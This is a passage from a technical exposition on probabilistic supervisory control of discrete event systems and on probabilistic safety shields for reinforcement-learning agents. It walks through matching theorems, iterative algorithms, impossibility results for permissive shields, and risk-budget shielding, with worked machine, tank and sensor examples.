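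Lawford and Wonham introduced supervisors that block events at random in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic DES* (1993), where "DES" stands for discrete event systems, which jump from state to state. They gave conditions under which such a supervisor can produce a desired set of probabilities, but proved them only in part. Postma and Lawford completed the proof and added an algorithm in *Computation of Probabilistic Supervisory Controllers for Model Matching*.

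### Plants that choose their own events

A *probabilistic generator* is an automaton that gives each event a probability of occurring next in the current state. These probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so the plant never stops. The probability of a string of events is the product of the probabilities of its events, each taken in the state where it occurs.

After every event, a *probabilistic supervisor* tosses a separate biased coin for each controllable event that could come next to decide whether to enable it. Uncontrollable events always stay enabled. One of the enabled events then occurs. If p(σ) is the plant's probability for the event σ, an enabled σ occurs with probability p(σ) divided by the sum of p over all enabled events. This rule assumes that when an event is disabled, the plant always does something else instead, as the example machine does.

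Consider a plant with a single state and three events, an example that Pantelic uses. Event *a* has probability 0.6, *b* has 0.2 and *u* has 0.2, and only *u* is uncontrollable. The designer wants 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 instead. A supervisor without randomness has four options:

| Enabled events | *a* | *b* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *a* and *u* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *b* and *u* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
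| *u* only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of them gives the wanted probabilities, but a random mixture of them does.

In the *matching problem*, the designer specifies the desired behaviour as a second generator, the *target*, and looks for a supervisor under which every string of events has the same probability as in the target. If the match is exact, the designer can calculate every kind of risk from the target alone. The method doesn't check whether the target is safe enough, so the designer has to build the limit on harm into the target beforehand.

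### Which targets a supervisor can match

The theorem compares plant and target after every string that the target can produce. Let p be the plant's probabilities at that point and r the target's. Let P be the total of p over the uncontrollable events, and R the total of r over the same events. A matching supervisor exists if and only if, after every such string, the plant and the target allow the same uncontrollable events, the target contains no controllable event that the plant can't produce, and, wherever uncontrollable events are possible,

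- r(u)/R = p(u)/P for every uncontrollable event u
- r(c)/R ≤ p(c)/P for every controllable event c.

The requirements about which events are possible are classical controllability, applied state by state. The two formulas are new.

*The supervisor can't change the ratios among the probabilities of uncontrollable events.* It always enables all of them, and they share any probability gained from disabled events in proportion to their original probabilities. If "fine" is 19 times as likely as "harm" when a worn machine runs, it remains 19 times as likely under every supervisor, so a target ratio of 99 is unattainable.

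*Each controllable event's probability has an upper limit.* An enabled event c is p(c)/P times as likely as all the uncontrollable events together, and a disabled one can't happen. Averaged over the coin tosses, the ratio is therefore at most p(c)/P, and it reaches that value only if c is always enabled. In the example, *b* and *u* are equally likely in the plant, so the supervisor can make *b* at most as likely as *u*. The target meets this limit, with 0.4 for *b* and 0.5 for *u*, but wouldn't if the two values were swapped.

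If every event possible in a state is controllable, neither formula applies, and the supervisor can give the plant's events any probability distribution as long as it never disables them all at once, which would stop the plant. Pantelic solves this case by always enabling the event with the highest ratio of r to p and treating it as uncontrollable.

Postma and Lawford prove that, under the proportional rule, enabling other events more often never raises the probability of an uncontrollable event and may lower it. Its probability is therefore lowest when everything is enabled, which is awkward for safety if the event is dangerous. For example, a tank's next event might be "drain" with probability 0.9, "refill" with 0.09 and "overflow" with 0.01, where only "drain" is controllable. Disabling "drain" raises the probability that the next event is an overflow from 0.01 to 0.1, and no supervisor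 can bring it below 0.01 in this state. A supervisor can make overflow rarer only by blocking earlier events so that the plant enters this state less often.

The test takes little computation, with a running time proportional to the number of plant states times the number of target states times the number of events. But the first formula requires exact equality between numbers that engineers usually estimate from data. If the ratio of "fine" to "harm" is 19 in the plant and 19.01 in the target, then by the theorem no exact match exists, even though the difference is too small to notice.

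### Computing the enabling probabilities

When the conditions hold, the designer still needs the bias of each coin. The coins depend on one another, because *a* gains probability whenever the supervisor disables *b*, and the reverse. Let x(a) and x(b) be the enabling probabilities. If *b* is enabled, *a* occurs with its own probability of 0.6, provided the supervisor enables it. If *b* is disabled, the probability of *a* rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. The average factor for *a* is

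h(a) = x(b) + 1.25 × (1 − x(b)),

and for *b* it is

h(b) = x(a) + 2.5 × (1 − x(a)).

A match requires 0.6 × x(a) × h(a) = 0.1 and 0.2 × x(b) × h(b) = 0.4.

Postma and Lawford's algorithm starts with both enabling probabilities at zero, calculates the factors, solves each equation for its own x, and repeats with the new values:

| Round | x(a) | x(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.800 |
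| 2 | 0.159 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.886 |

The estimates never fall from one step to the next. With everything disabled, the factors are at their largest, so the first estimates are too low. Enabling events more often reduces the factors, which raises the next estimates. The proof shows that no estimate exceeds 1 if the theorem's conditions hold. A rising sequence with an upper bound must converge, so the estimates approach a limit, which solves the equations.

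The limit is usually irrational, even if all the given probabilities are fractions. Here x(a) is a root of 45x² − 69x + 10 = 0. A computer can therefore only approximate the supervisor, though as closely as the designer likes. When Pantelic studied the algorithm, nobody had proved how fast it converges. In experiments, each extra decimal place of accuracy took at most five rounds in favourable cases and at most 25 in harder ones, and could take even more when uncontrollable events were very unlikely. The work per round also grows exponentially with the number of controllable events possible in a state, but that number is typically small.

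### Two sensors and one processor

*A Framework for Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems*, by Pantelic, Lawford and Postma, gives a more practical example. A robot has two sensors that share a processor, and each sensor repeatedly requests the processor, uses it and releases it. Sensor 1 might measure speed at a fixed rate, while sensor 2 warns of obstacles. Sensor 1 is much more active. Whenever both sensors have a possible next event, sensor 1's comes first with probability 0.95.

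Under the target, the sensors must never use the processor at the same time, and when both are waiting for it, sensor 2 should be four times as likely as sensor 1 to get it.

The supervisor can enforce the exclusion without randomness. While sensor 2 uses the processor and sensor 1 waits, the supervisor disables the event in which sensor 1 starts using it. The only event left is sensor 2 releasing the processor, so the probability of that event rises from 0.05 to 1. The release doesn't necessarily come sooner, because the model describes the order of events but not their timing.

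When both sensors are waiting, the plant gives the processor to sensor 1 with probability 0.95 and to sensor 2 with probability 0.05, and the target has 0.2 and 0.8. Both events are controllable, so this is the special case above. The ratio of wanted to actual probability is about 0.21 for sensor 1 and 16 for sensor 2, so the supervisor always enables sensor 2. Sensor 1 can then go first only if the supervisor enables it and the plant picks it, which requires

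x × 0.95 = 0.2, or x ≈ 0.2105.

Sensor 2 goes first whenever sensor 1 is disabled, and in 5% of the other cases. Its probability of going first is therefore 0.7895 + 0.2105 × 0.05 = 0.8, as required.

As with any random controller, the probability of 0.2 holds only before the draw. If the draw enables both sensors, sensor 1 goes first with probability 0.95.

### When no exact match exists

If the test fails, the designer can look for the closest attainable behaviour. Pantelic and Lawford (2012), in *Optimal Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems*, keep the target's exclusions as a hard requirement and let only the probabilities of the remaining strings deviate. Their method has four steps:

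1. Ignore the probabilities and compute the greatest safe behaviour, as in classical supervisory control.
2. Remove everything else from the target and rescale what remains. If the target gives three events 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first turns out to be unattainable, the others get 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Among the probabilities that satisfy the theorem's conditions, find those closest to the rescaled target.
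4. Compute the enabling probabilities with the matching algorithm.

The rescaling in step 2 is a default, and Pantelic and Lawford let the designer rebalance the remaining probabilities in any other way. They argue that a designer who learns that part of the target is unattainable has no reason to insist on the original probabilities. With some extra processing, the method can also measure closeness to the original target. *A pseudometric in supervisory control of probabilistic discrete event systems* (Pantelic and Lawford, 2012) provides the way to approximate one generator by another with a prescribed structure that this variant needs.

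Step 3 requires a measure of distance. A plain test of equivalence is no use, because it treats two systems whose probabilities differ in the fifth decimal as no more alike than two with no events in common. The method uses a *pseudometric*, a distance that can be zero between two different states if they behave identically. For two states with event probabilities p and p′, it is

D = Σ [max(p − p′, 0) + γ × min(p, p′) × D′],

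where the sum covers all events, D′ is the distance between the two states that the event leads to, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The first term measures how much the two systems disagree about the next event. The second carries forward later disagreements, with less weight the later they come. Since the theorem's conditions are linear in the wanted probabilities, a linear program can minimise the distance for each pair of corresponding states. The method repeats these programs until the total distance is within a preset accuracy of the minimum.

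That accuracy only bounds the error in approximating the optimum. The best attainable behaviour may still be far from the target, and even a small distance can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose a plant causes harm with probability 0.001 at each step and idles forever after the first harm. The target is the same except that the probability is 0.0001, and the supervisor can't influence either event. With γ = 0.9, the distance is about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the risk over 1,000 steps is 63% in the plant and 9.5% in the target. With γ = 0.999, the distance is 0.45, which reflects the difference in risk much better. An owner who cares about long runs should ask for a discount factor close to 1 and should always calculate the risk of the final controlled plant directly.

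### Minimum probabilities for permitted behaviour

A designer may not need exact probabilities. Kumar and Garg (2001), in *Control of stochastic discrete event systems modeled by probabilistic languages*, require that illegal strings never occur and that each legal string has at least a specified probability. Such a minimum can ensure that a machine still does its job often enough. Their supervisor does not randomize, so it is the special case in which every enabling probability is 0 or 1. They give a condition under which a supervisor exists, an algorithm that tests this condition when finite automata can generate the behaviours, and a way to compute a maximally permissive supervisor while the plant runs.

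A supervisor that doesn't randomize may be unable to meet even low minimum probabilities. Suppose each of the two waiting sensors must go first with probability at least 0.1. If the supervisor enables both, sensor 2 goes first with probability only 0.05. If it disables one, that sensor has zero probability of going first. The random supervisor above meets both minimums comfortably.

Neither approach sets an upper limit on the probability of a harm that can't be excluded. Earlier research by Lin, Li and others came closer to doing so. *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Deng, Yang and Qiu, 2018) describes their work on "soft" specifications, which a plant may violate to a tolerable extent.

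### When some events are invisible

The matching theorem assumes that the supervisor sees every event. Deng and colleagues drop this assumption, but they also change what happens to the probability of a disabled event. It is no longer shared among the other events and becomes the probability that nothing more happens. Their example is a call centre that stops taking complaints at busy hours. Customers with other questions don't ring more often, so the staff have more free time. In the tank example, disabling "drain" would leave the probability of overflow at 0.01 under this rule but raise it to 0.1 under the proportional rule. The right rule depends on the physical plant, and a guarantee proved under one rule may not hold for a plant that follows the other.

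Their rule makes the mathematics simpler. A random supervisor multiplies the probability of each controllable event by a factor between 0 and 1, namely the probability that it enables the event, and leaves uncontrollable events unchanged. Deng and colleagues prove that a supervisor can produce a target, none of whose event probabilities exceeds the plant's, if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Probabilistic controllability*: every uncontrollable event has the same probability in the target as in the plant.
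- *Probabilistic observability*: if two histories look the same to the supervisor, the target reduces each controllable event by the same factor after both.

The second condition is necessary because a supervisor that can't tell two histories apart has to enable each event with the same probability after both. The theorem also shows how to design the supervisor, since the factors in the target are the enabling probabilities. Both conditions have polynomial-time tests, though the running time of the observability test grows with the square of the number of states in the plant and in the target.

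Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that turns left or right with equal probability when it meets an obstacle straight ahead. The designer wants it to explore the left and right areas in the ratio 5 to 4, so the supervisor must enable right turns with probability 0.8. If there is also an obstacle on the left, the robot can only turn right, and the supervisor must always allow it. If the supervisor can observe neither kind of obstacle, it can't tell when to use each probability, so no supervisor can meet the target. If it can observe an obstacle straight ahead, the target can be met, but the robot stops with probability 0.1 at such an obstacle because the blocked right turns don't become left turns. Under the proportional rule, a supervisor that enabled right turns with probability 8/9 would achieve the same ratio without stopping the robot.

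When a target is unattainable, Deng and colleagues compute the *smallest* attainable behaviour that contains it. This behaviour always exists, because the common part of two behaviours that meet both conditions also meets them. It gives every event at least the probability the target does, and may allow strings that the target excluded. If the target sets limits on harm, the approximation can exceed them, so Pantelic and Lawford's approach of excluding forbidden strings first is safer.

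### Why an MDP controller has nothing to choose

Probabilistic generators and Markov decision processes (MDPs) both consist of states, labelled arrows and probabilities, but the controller chooses the label in an MDP, while the plant determines it in a generator.

Turning each event of a generator into an action, so that MDP software can be used, loses the events' probabilities. Each event leads to only one next state, so every transition has probability 1. Pantelic and colleagues describe a translation that keeps the probabilities. It adds an artificial event to each state, which randomly selects one of the plant's events with the right probability and moves the plant to an intermediate state where only that event can happen. The result is a valid MDP, so tools that check the probabilities of an MDP's behaviour can analyse it. But every state has exactly one action, so an MDP controller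 can't influence what happens.

In the other direction, Pantelic and colleagues show that an MDP whose states record which events are currently enabled can represent a probabilistic supervisor. A generator can represent an MDP policy, though it may need extra labels to show which state each event leads to. The plant model in each framework can thus represent the controller in the other, and the paper suggests that results could carry over between them.

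The linear program for constrained MDPs does apply if the action is defined as the *set of enabled events*. The controller chooses a set in each state, and the proportional rule then gives the probability of each next event. This formulation suits an owner who has a limit on harm but no particular target probabilities, because the program finds the best ones. Every mixture of these sets satisfies the theorem's conditions, so they don't need to be checked separately. For the operator who runs a worn machine four times out of five, one solution under a limit of 0.001 is to enable both "run" and "repair" at 4.9% of the steps in the worn state and only "repair" at the rest.

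## Checking each action as it is proposed

The methods so far produce a controller. Often one already exists, as a human operator or a trained neural network, and the owner wants a filter that intervenes only when the limit is at risk. In this section an *agent* proposes each action and a shield checks it. The limit is a whole-run bound, and the shield has the plant's exact probabilities but no access to the agent's policy. At each step the shield receives the history and the proposal, which may be a random choice among several actions. It either lets the proposal through or replaces it with the safest actions available.

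Most of these shields rely on the *minimum risk* of a state, the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from there. It is 1 minus the highest achievable probability of staying safe for ever, so for the machine it is 0 in the normal state and 0.001 in the worn state. The minimum risk of an action is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and is as careful as possible afterwards. Running a normal machine has a minimum risk of 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, and running a worn one has a minimum risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051.

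### A test that leaves out the limit

The common probabilistic shield, which Jansen and others proposed in 2020, allows an action if δ times the action's minimum risk is no greater than the minimum risk of the current state. With δ = 0.5, for example, it allows actions whose minimum risk is up to twice that of the current state.

Heck and colleagues, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how this goes wrong in a plant with three stages. In each of the first two stages, a careful action carries no risk and a hasty one causes harm with probability 0.1. The third stage causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The minimum risk from any stage onward is therefore 0.1. A hasty action raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than double, so the shield allows it both times. An agent that is hasty twice has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the owner's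 limit is 0.2, the agent may be hasty once, but not twice. With ten such stages before the last one, the shield would allow a total risk of 0.69.

Whether the second hasty action is acceptable depends on what the agent did at the first stage, but the test does not use the history or the owner's limit. With δ = 1, the test is safe because it allows only the safest actions, as the classical shield does. But for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a plant in which the shield allows a policy that exceeds the limit.

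The same test can be far too strict. If the minimum risk of the current state is zero, every action with any risk fails, no matter how small the risk or how high the limit. A new machine could then only go slow. An additive version avoids this by letting the minimum risk rise by a fixed amount at each step. With an allowance of 0.001, the operator can run a normal machine but must repair a worn one. However, the operator can keep doing this indefinitely, and over 1,000 steps "run then repair" has a risk of about 28%.

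### Why no filter can be both safe and maximally permissive

An ideal shield is *safe*, meaning that every agent stays within the limit once the shield has corrected it, and *maximally permissive*, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose own policy already meets the limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield has both properties. It blocks exactly those actions after which the agent could no longer guarantee that it avoids harm.

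Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both properties. In the example for a limit of 0.5, the plant moves from the start state to a left or right branch state with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In either branch, the agent can choose an action that is certain to lead to the harm state or one that is certain to lead to the safe end state.

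| Policy | In the left branch | In the right branch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful action | harmless action | 0.5 |
| B | harmless action | harmful action | 0.5 |
| C | harmful action | harmful action | 1 |

A and B meet the limit, and C doesn't. Suppose the plant has gone left and the agent proposes the harmful action. There are two possibilities:

- The shield blocks it. The agent may have been following A, which is safe, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
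- The shield allows it. To stop C, it must then block the harmful action in the right branch. But an agent that proposes the harmful action there may be following B, which is also safe, so again the shield is not maximally permissive.

Changing the plant's first step extends the proof to any other limit ν. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The plant goes left with probability x, right with probability x, straight to harm with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the safe end. Policies A and B then have a risk of exactly ν, and C has a risk of ν + x.

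A faster computer or a better model of the plant would not help, because the shield has to judge a policy from a single history, which doesn't determine the policy's risk. In the left branch, A and C have identical histories and make identical proposals. They differ only in what they would have done in the right branch, which this run never enters. The limit, however, applies to the probability of harm over all possible runs.

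This difficulty does not arise when the limit is zero, because a policy is then harmless exactly when each of its possible histories is harmless. A shield that allows two policies must also allow any policy that follows the first in some histories and the second in the others. If the two policies are harmless, the combined policy is too, for the same reason that a union of controllable behaviours is controllable.

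### Assuming the best or the worst about other histories

A shield that can't observe the other branches can still rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues build two shields on such assumptions, and both start by splitting a policy's total risk into parts. Whenever the agent makes a choice that isn't the safest one, the minimum risk rises. If each rise is multiplied by the probability of the history in which it occurs, the results over *all* histories add up to the amount by which the policy's total risk exceeds the minimum risk at the start.

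The *optimistic* shield adds up only the terms along the history that has actually occurred:

incurred risk = Σ P(history up to step k) × (minimum risk of the choice at step k − minimum risk of the state at step k).

The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as this sum is at most the limit minus the minimum risk at the start. No term is negative, so a partial sum can't exceed the full sum, and a policy within the limit never fails the test. The shield is therefore maximally permissive. Its safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that *some* safe policy would have made the same choices in this history.

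In the three-stage plant with a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield works well. It allows the first hasty action, which brings the sum to 0.09, just under the allowance of 0.1, and blocks the second, which would bring the sum to 0.171. This plant has only one path apart from those that end in harm, so the sum leaves out no risk from other branches. In the two-branch plant, the harmful action adds 0.5 in either branch, and the shield allows it in both. The problem grows with the number of branches. With 1,000 equally likely branches and a limit of 0.001, the shield would allow the harmful action in every branch, and harm would be certain.

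The *pessimistic* shield starts from the maximum risk, the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered this maximum, again weighting each reduction by the probability of its history. Until the sum reaches the difference between the maximum risk at the start and the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. After that, the policy would stay within the limit even if the agent took the riskiest actions in every other branch. This shield is safe, but it may block any agent whose behaviour so far is consistent with some unsafe policy.

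Suppose an agent in the three-stage plant tosses a fair coin at the first stage to decide whether to be hasty. Its incurred risk is 0.045, so the optimistic shield allows the toss. The pessimistic shield requires the maximum risk to fall by at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The toss lowers it by only 0.0405, so the shield makes the agent take the careful action. That lowers the maximum risk by 0.081, so the agent may be hasty at the second stage. In the two-branch plant, the pessimistic shield never allows a harmful action, although the limit would permit one.

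### Saturated shields

Some safe shields between these extremes would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues call these shields *saturated*. In the two-branch plant, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Infinitely many others fall between these two, allowing the action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these shields allows everything another one does, so someone has to choose between them, as with the worker's guard and the start button on the press.

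Every MDP has at least one saturated shield for every limit that some policy can meet. The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to construct one. If the plant can never return to an earlier state, linear programming can compute one. For other plants, the paper builds safe shields step by step from records of the actions an agent proposes.

The *offline* construction uses a log of histories and proposals:

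1. Start with the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next proposal from the log and add it, together with the choices that lead up to it, to what the shield allows.
3. Calculate the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow. If it is within the limit, keep the addition. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log is finished.

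The shield is safe after every round, so the engineer can stop at any time. At the end, it treats every proposal in the log exactly as some saturated shield would. Which actions it allows depends on the order of the log. If the harmful action on the left comes first, the shield allows it and then can't allow the one on the right. An early action of little use can therefore use up the permitted risk and block a more valuable one later.

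The *online* construction needs no log. It begins with the classical shield, records what the agent proposes during an episode, and enlarges the shield between episodes. The shield therefore always blocks a risky proposal the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

For safety, the shield must not change until the episode ends. Suppose it could change during the episode. If the plant went left, the shield would find that the harmful action there fits within the limit and allow it. If the plant went right, the same calculation would allow the harmful action there. Each enlarged shield is safe on its own, but an agent that follows policy C would be allowed to act harmfully in either branch and would be certain to do harm. Fixing the shield before the episode settles which branch may contain the risk before the plant takes one of them. The limit then holds for each episode separately.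 With a limit of 1%, an owner should still be prepared for up to one harmful episode in a hundred.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power manager with a limited battery, and two grids over which a drone makes deliveries. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. On each, they compared an agent that ignores safety, a timid one and one that acts at random, with three limits for each agent. The offline shield learned from a million steps of the same agent that it then filtered. Each cell in the table gives the risk, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. All the rows are for agents that ignore safety.

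| Model and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive | Optimistic | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power manager, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 16.1%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% |
| smaller drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 24.2%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| larger drone grid, 5% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 5.2%, 26% | 5.0%, 26% |
| larger drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 20.0%, 74% |

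The offline shield used almost exactly the risk the limit allowed. The additive shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all. Its one good result was on the larger grid with a limit of 20%, where it allowed more than the offline shield and stayed within the limit. But its definition doesn't ensure that it stays within the limit, and on the power manager it allowed almost ten times the permitted risk. The shield with the relative factor allowed nothing beyond the classical shield in any test, because the minimum risk at the start was zero in all four models. The pessimistic shield was hardly better.

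The online shield allowed slightly fewer choices than the offline one in most cases, with a larger gap on the smaller drone grid, where it allowed 54% instead of 66%. The risks for the online and optimistic shields need some caution because they were measured in simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the others were calculated exactly. The optimistic shield interfered with almost none of the power manager's choices, yet the table gives a risk of 16% with it and 48% without any shield, probably because the episodes were short. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than these measurements that the online shield is safe.

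The logs helped less when the agent behaved unpredictably. For the random agent on the smaller drone grid, the offline shield allowed 72% of choices, no more than the classical one. Such an agent seldom repeats a long history, so data about one history was probably of little use later. A *memoryless* version, which uses only the current state and pools all histories that lead there, allowed 81% with a limit of 20%. In many other tests, it allowed much less than the offline shield. All these shields had modest overhead. Even the online shield handled at least 700 proposals per second, against some 2,000 to 3,000 for the classical shield, and none of the constructed shields needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

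### Carrying the risk budget in the state

A different approach gives the agent a budget of risk and lets it decide where to spend it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, which is the probability of harm still allowed from that point on. At the start, q equals the limit. At each step, the agent proposes an action a and also a budget v(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

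- Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ q, so that the average of the new budgets is no greater than the current one
- v(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′, where m(s′) is the minimum risk, which is 1 for a harmful state.

The plant then moves to one of the possible states, and the budget for that state becomes the new q. If the agent randomises over actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions, weighted by their probabilities.

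These two rules guarantee the whole-run bound. The first keeps the average budget from rising above its starting limit, and the second makes the budget 1 whenever harm occurs. For any time T, we can take each run's budget at its first harm, or at T if no harm has occurred by then. The average of these budgets is at least the probability of harm by T, because every run with harm by T contributes a 1. The average is also at most the starting limit, so the probability of harm by T is at most that limit.

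The second rule also ensures that the agent never gets stuck, since a budget of at least the minimum risk is always enough for the safest action. Any error in computing the minimum risk must therefore be an overestimate. The standard algorithm, value iteration, approaches the minimum risk from below, so stopping it early could let the agent enter a state whose minimum risk exceeds its budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use variants that produce an upper bound.

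If the minimum risk is exact, the best policy for the model with budgets is also the best of all safe policies for the original model, including those with memory. If an upper bound is used instead, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound becomes tighter, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The model with budgets has a continuous quantity in its state, so the 2025 paper trains a neural network on it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training affects only how much reward the agent earns. The limit holds from the first training episode because the rules enforce it.

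The experiments covered six environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, the agent must cross a 20 × 20 grid, slips in a random direction 4% of the time, and must keep its probability of falling into lava to at most 1%. PPO without a shield quickly learned to take the direct route, which is too dangerous. With the shield, it took longer but found the safe way round and earned nearly the full reward. The largest environment was a version of Pac-Man in which the shield tracks only the player and the ghost, which still gives more than 100,000 states. In all six environments, the shielded agent kept to the limit during and after training. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two well-known algorithms that learn to respect a limit by trial and error, also appeared to learn the constraint but earned much less reward.

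### What the agent has to announce

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) states that the robust version of this shield admits every safe policy and only safe policies. This seems to be the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible.

The two papers mean different things by a shield. In the impossibility theorem, the shield receives the history and the proposed action. With risk budgets, it also receives the agent's division of the budget among the possible next states, and it receives this *before* the plant moves. In the two-branch plant with a limit of 0.5, the announcements at the start are:

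| Policy | Budget for the left | Budget for the right | Average | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

When the plant goes left, an agent that follows A arrives with a budget of 1 and may take the harmful action. An agent that follows C can't arrive with a budget of 1 in both branches, so the shield must block the harmful action in at least one. The impossibility proof relied on A and C being indistinguishable in the left branch, but here the state includes the budget, which already determines what the agent may do on the right.

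Every safe policy has a suitable announcement. For each possible next state, the agent can announce its own probability of doing harm from there on. These probabilities average to its current risk, which is within the budget, and none can be below the minimum risk. So if the minimum risk is exact, the shield admits every safe policy when it comes with a suitable announcement. If an agent follows the safe policy A but announces 0.5 for each branch, the shield will still interfere on the left. Safety doesn't depend on a correct announcement. An agent that announces a budget of 0 for the right branch and then tries to do harm there will fail.

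An owner can't place such a shield in front of a human operator or an old controller that produces only actions, because the shield also needs a division of the budget. A fixed rule can supply one, such as "give every possible next state the same budget". The resulting shield remains safe, but the impossibility theorem applies to it, so it has to interfere with some safe agents. In the two-branch plant, the fixed divisions (p, 1 − p) give exactly the saturated shields described above. The logs in the offline construction serve a similar purpose to the rule, because they show in which branches a particular agent tends to take its risks.

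### When the probabilities lie within known ranges

The robust shield works with a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. An imaginary adversary picks from this set at every step and may take the history into account. The first budget rule now requires the average of the new budgets to stay within the current one under the worst probabilities in the set. The minimum risk likewise becomes the lowest risk that a policy can guarantee against the adversary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules meets the limit if the sets contain the true probabilities. They obtain the sets by sampling the plant, but the proof doesn't depend on how the sets are obtained.

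For example, suppose the machine's owner knows only that a repair fails with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002. The worst case is 0.002, so a limit of 1% allows five repairs, for a total risk of at most 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 0.00996. If the true figure is 0.0005, those five repairs have a total risk of only about 0.0025, and three quarters of the allowed risk goes unused.

The theorem about what the shield allows is weaker than the paper's summary of it. For every policy that meets the limit against the adversary, the shield admits some policy that earns at least as much reward, apart from a small loss. Let e be the largest error in the computed minimum risk, and let g be the gap between the limit and the computed minimum risk at the start. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2B × e/(e + g). With a limit of 0.01, a computed minimum risk of 0 at the start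 and an error of 0.0001, this is about 2% of B. There is no loss when the minimum risk is computed exactly. The theorem requires g to be above zero. If the shield observes only a simplified state, the theorem also requires that the full history can always be recovered from the simplified one.

This is an approximation bound on the reward. The limit on harm has no tolerance at all.

### Ten repairs for the machine

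A controller that counts repairs can keep the machine's risk over 1,000 steps below 1% by going slow after the tenth. Risk budgets lead to the same rule. The machine starts in the normal state with q = 0.01. The simplest rule gives both outcomes of a run, "worn" and "still normal", the same budget as before. Only repairs then use it up. A repair does harm with probability 0.001, and harm requires a budget of 1, so the budget q′ after a successful repair has to satisfy

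0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × q′ ≤ q.

The largest possible q′ is (q − 0.001)/0.999. The budget is 0.0090 after one repair, 0.0050 after five, 0.00105 after nine and 0.000045 after ten. Another run would then carry a risk of at least 0.0005, which exceeds the budget, so only "slow" remains. The total risk is about 0.00996. Running a worn machine is ruled out from the start because it would require a budget of at least 0.051.

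The rule amounts to a counter that any operator can work with. The shields in this section treat an operator who makes no random choices very differently under the same limit of 1%:

| Shield | Riskiest behaviour it allows | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| additive, 0.001 per step | run and repair without end | about 28% |
| optimistic | repair at first, then run the worn machine until it does harm | almost 100% |
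| pessimistic | go slow for 999 steps, then run once | 0 |
| counter | ten repairs, then go slow | 0.996% |

The optimistic shield's failure is the most surprising. It happens because the shield weights each risk by the probability of the history that led to it. Every run of a normal machine ends in one of two equally likely ways, so any particular history of seven runs has a probability of less than 0.008. Running a worn machine until it does harm after such a history therefore adds less than 0.008 to the incurred risk. The total, including the risk from earlier runs, is still under 0.01, so the shield permits it. The shield makes the same calculation after every other history of that length, so harm becomes practically certain.

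The counter is safe but not maximally permissive, as the impossibility theorem would suggest. For example, an operator might plan to allow up to 20 repairs if the first run wears the machine, and otherwise always go slow after that run. The plan's total risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999²⁰), or about 0.0099, which is within the limit, but the counter would still stop the operator after the tenth repair. A shield with announced budgets would allow the plan if the operator assigned a budget of 0.02 to the worn state and 0 to the normal one before the first run.

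The robust version lets the agent choose its announcements at random, as long as they fit the budget on average. The agent could, with a probability of 3.5%, claim a budget of about 28% and run and repair for all 1,000 steps, and otherwise go slow throughout. This earns about 4.09 per step, slightly more than the counter's 4.08, because only the first harm in a run counts against the limit. But anyone working next to a machine that has drawn the large budget faces a 28% risk of harm. An owner who objects can forbid random announcements or limit how far any single budget may rise.

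Once harm has occurred, the budget is 1 and the rules allow every action for the rest of the run, including running a worn machine, because a whole-run bound limits only the probability of a first harm. If the machine will be used again after an accident, the owner should end the run and set a new budget before restarting it.

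## Learning a safe policy when the probabilities are unknown

Ten repairs keep the machine within a 1% risk limit because only one repair in a thousand fails. An owner who wrongly estimated the failure rate at one in ten thousand would allow 100 repairs, and the true risk would be 9.5%. Often nobody knows the failure rate, so the controller has to learn from experience which actions produce rewards and which cause harm.

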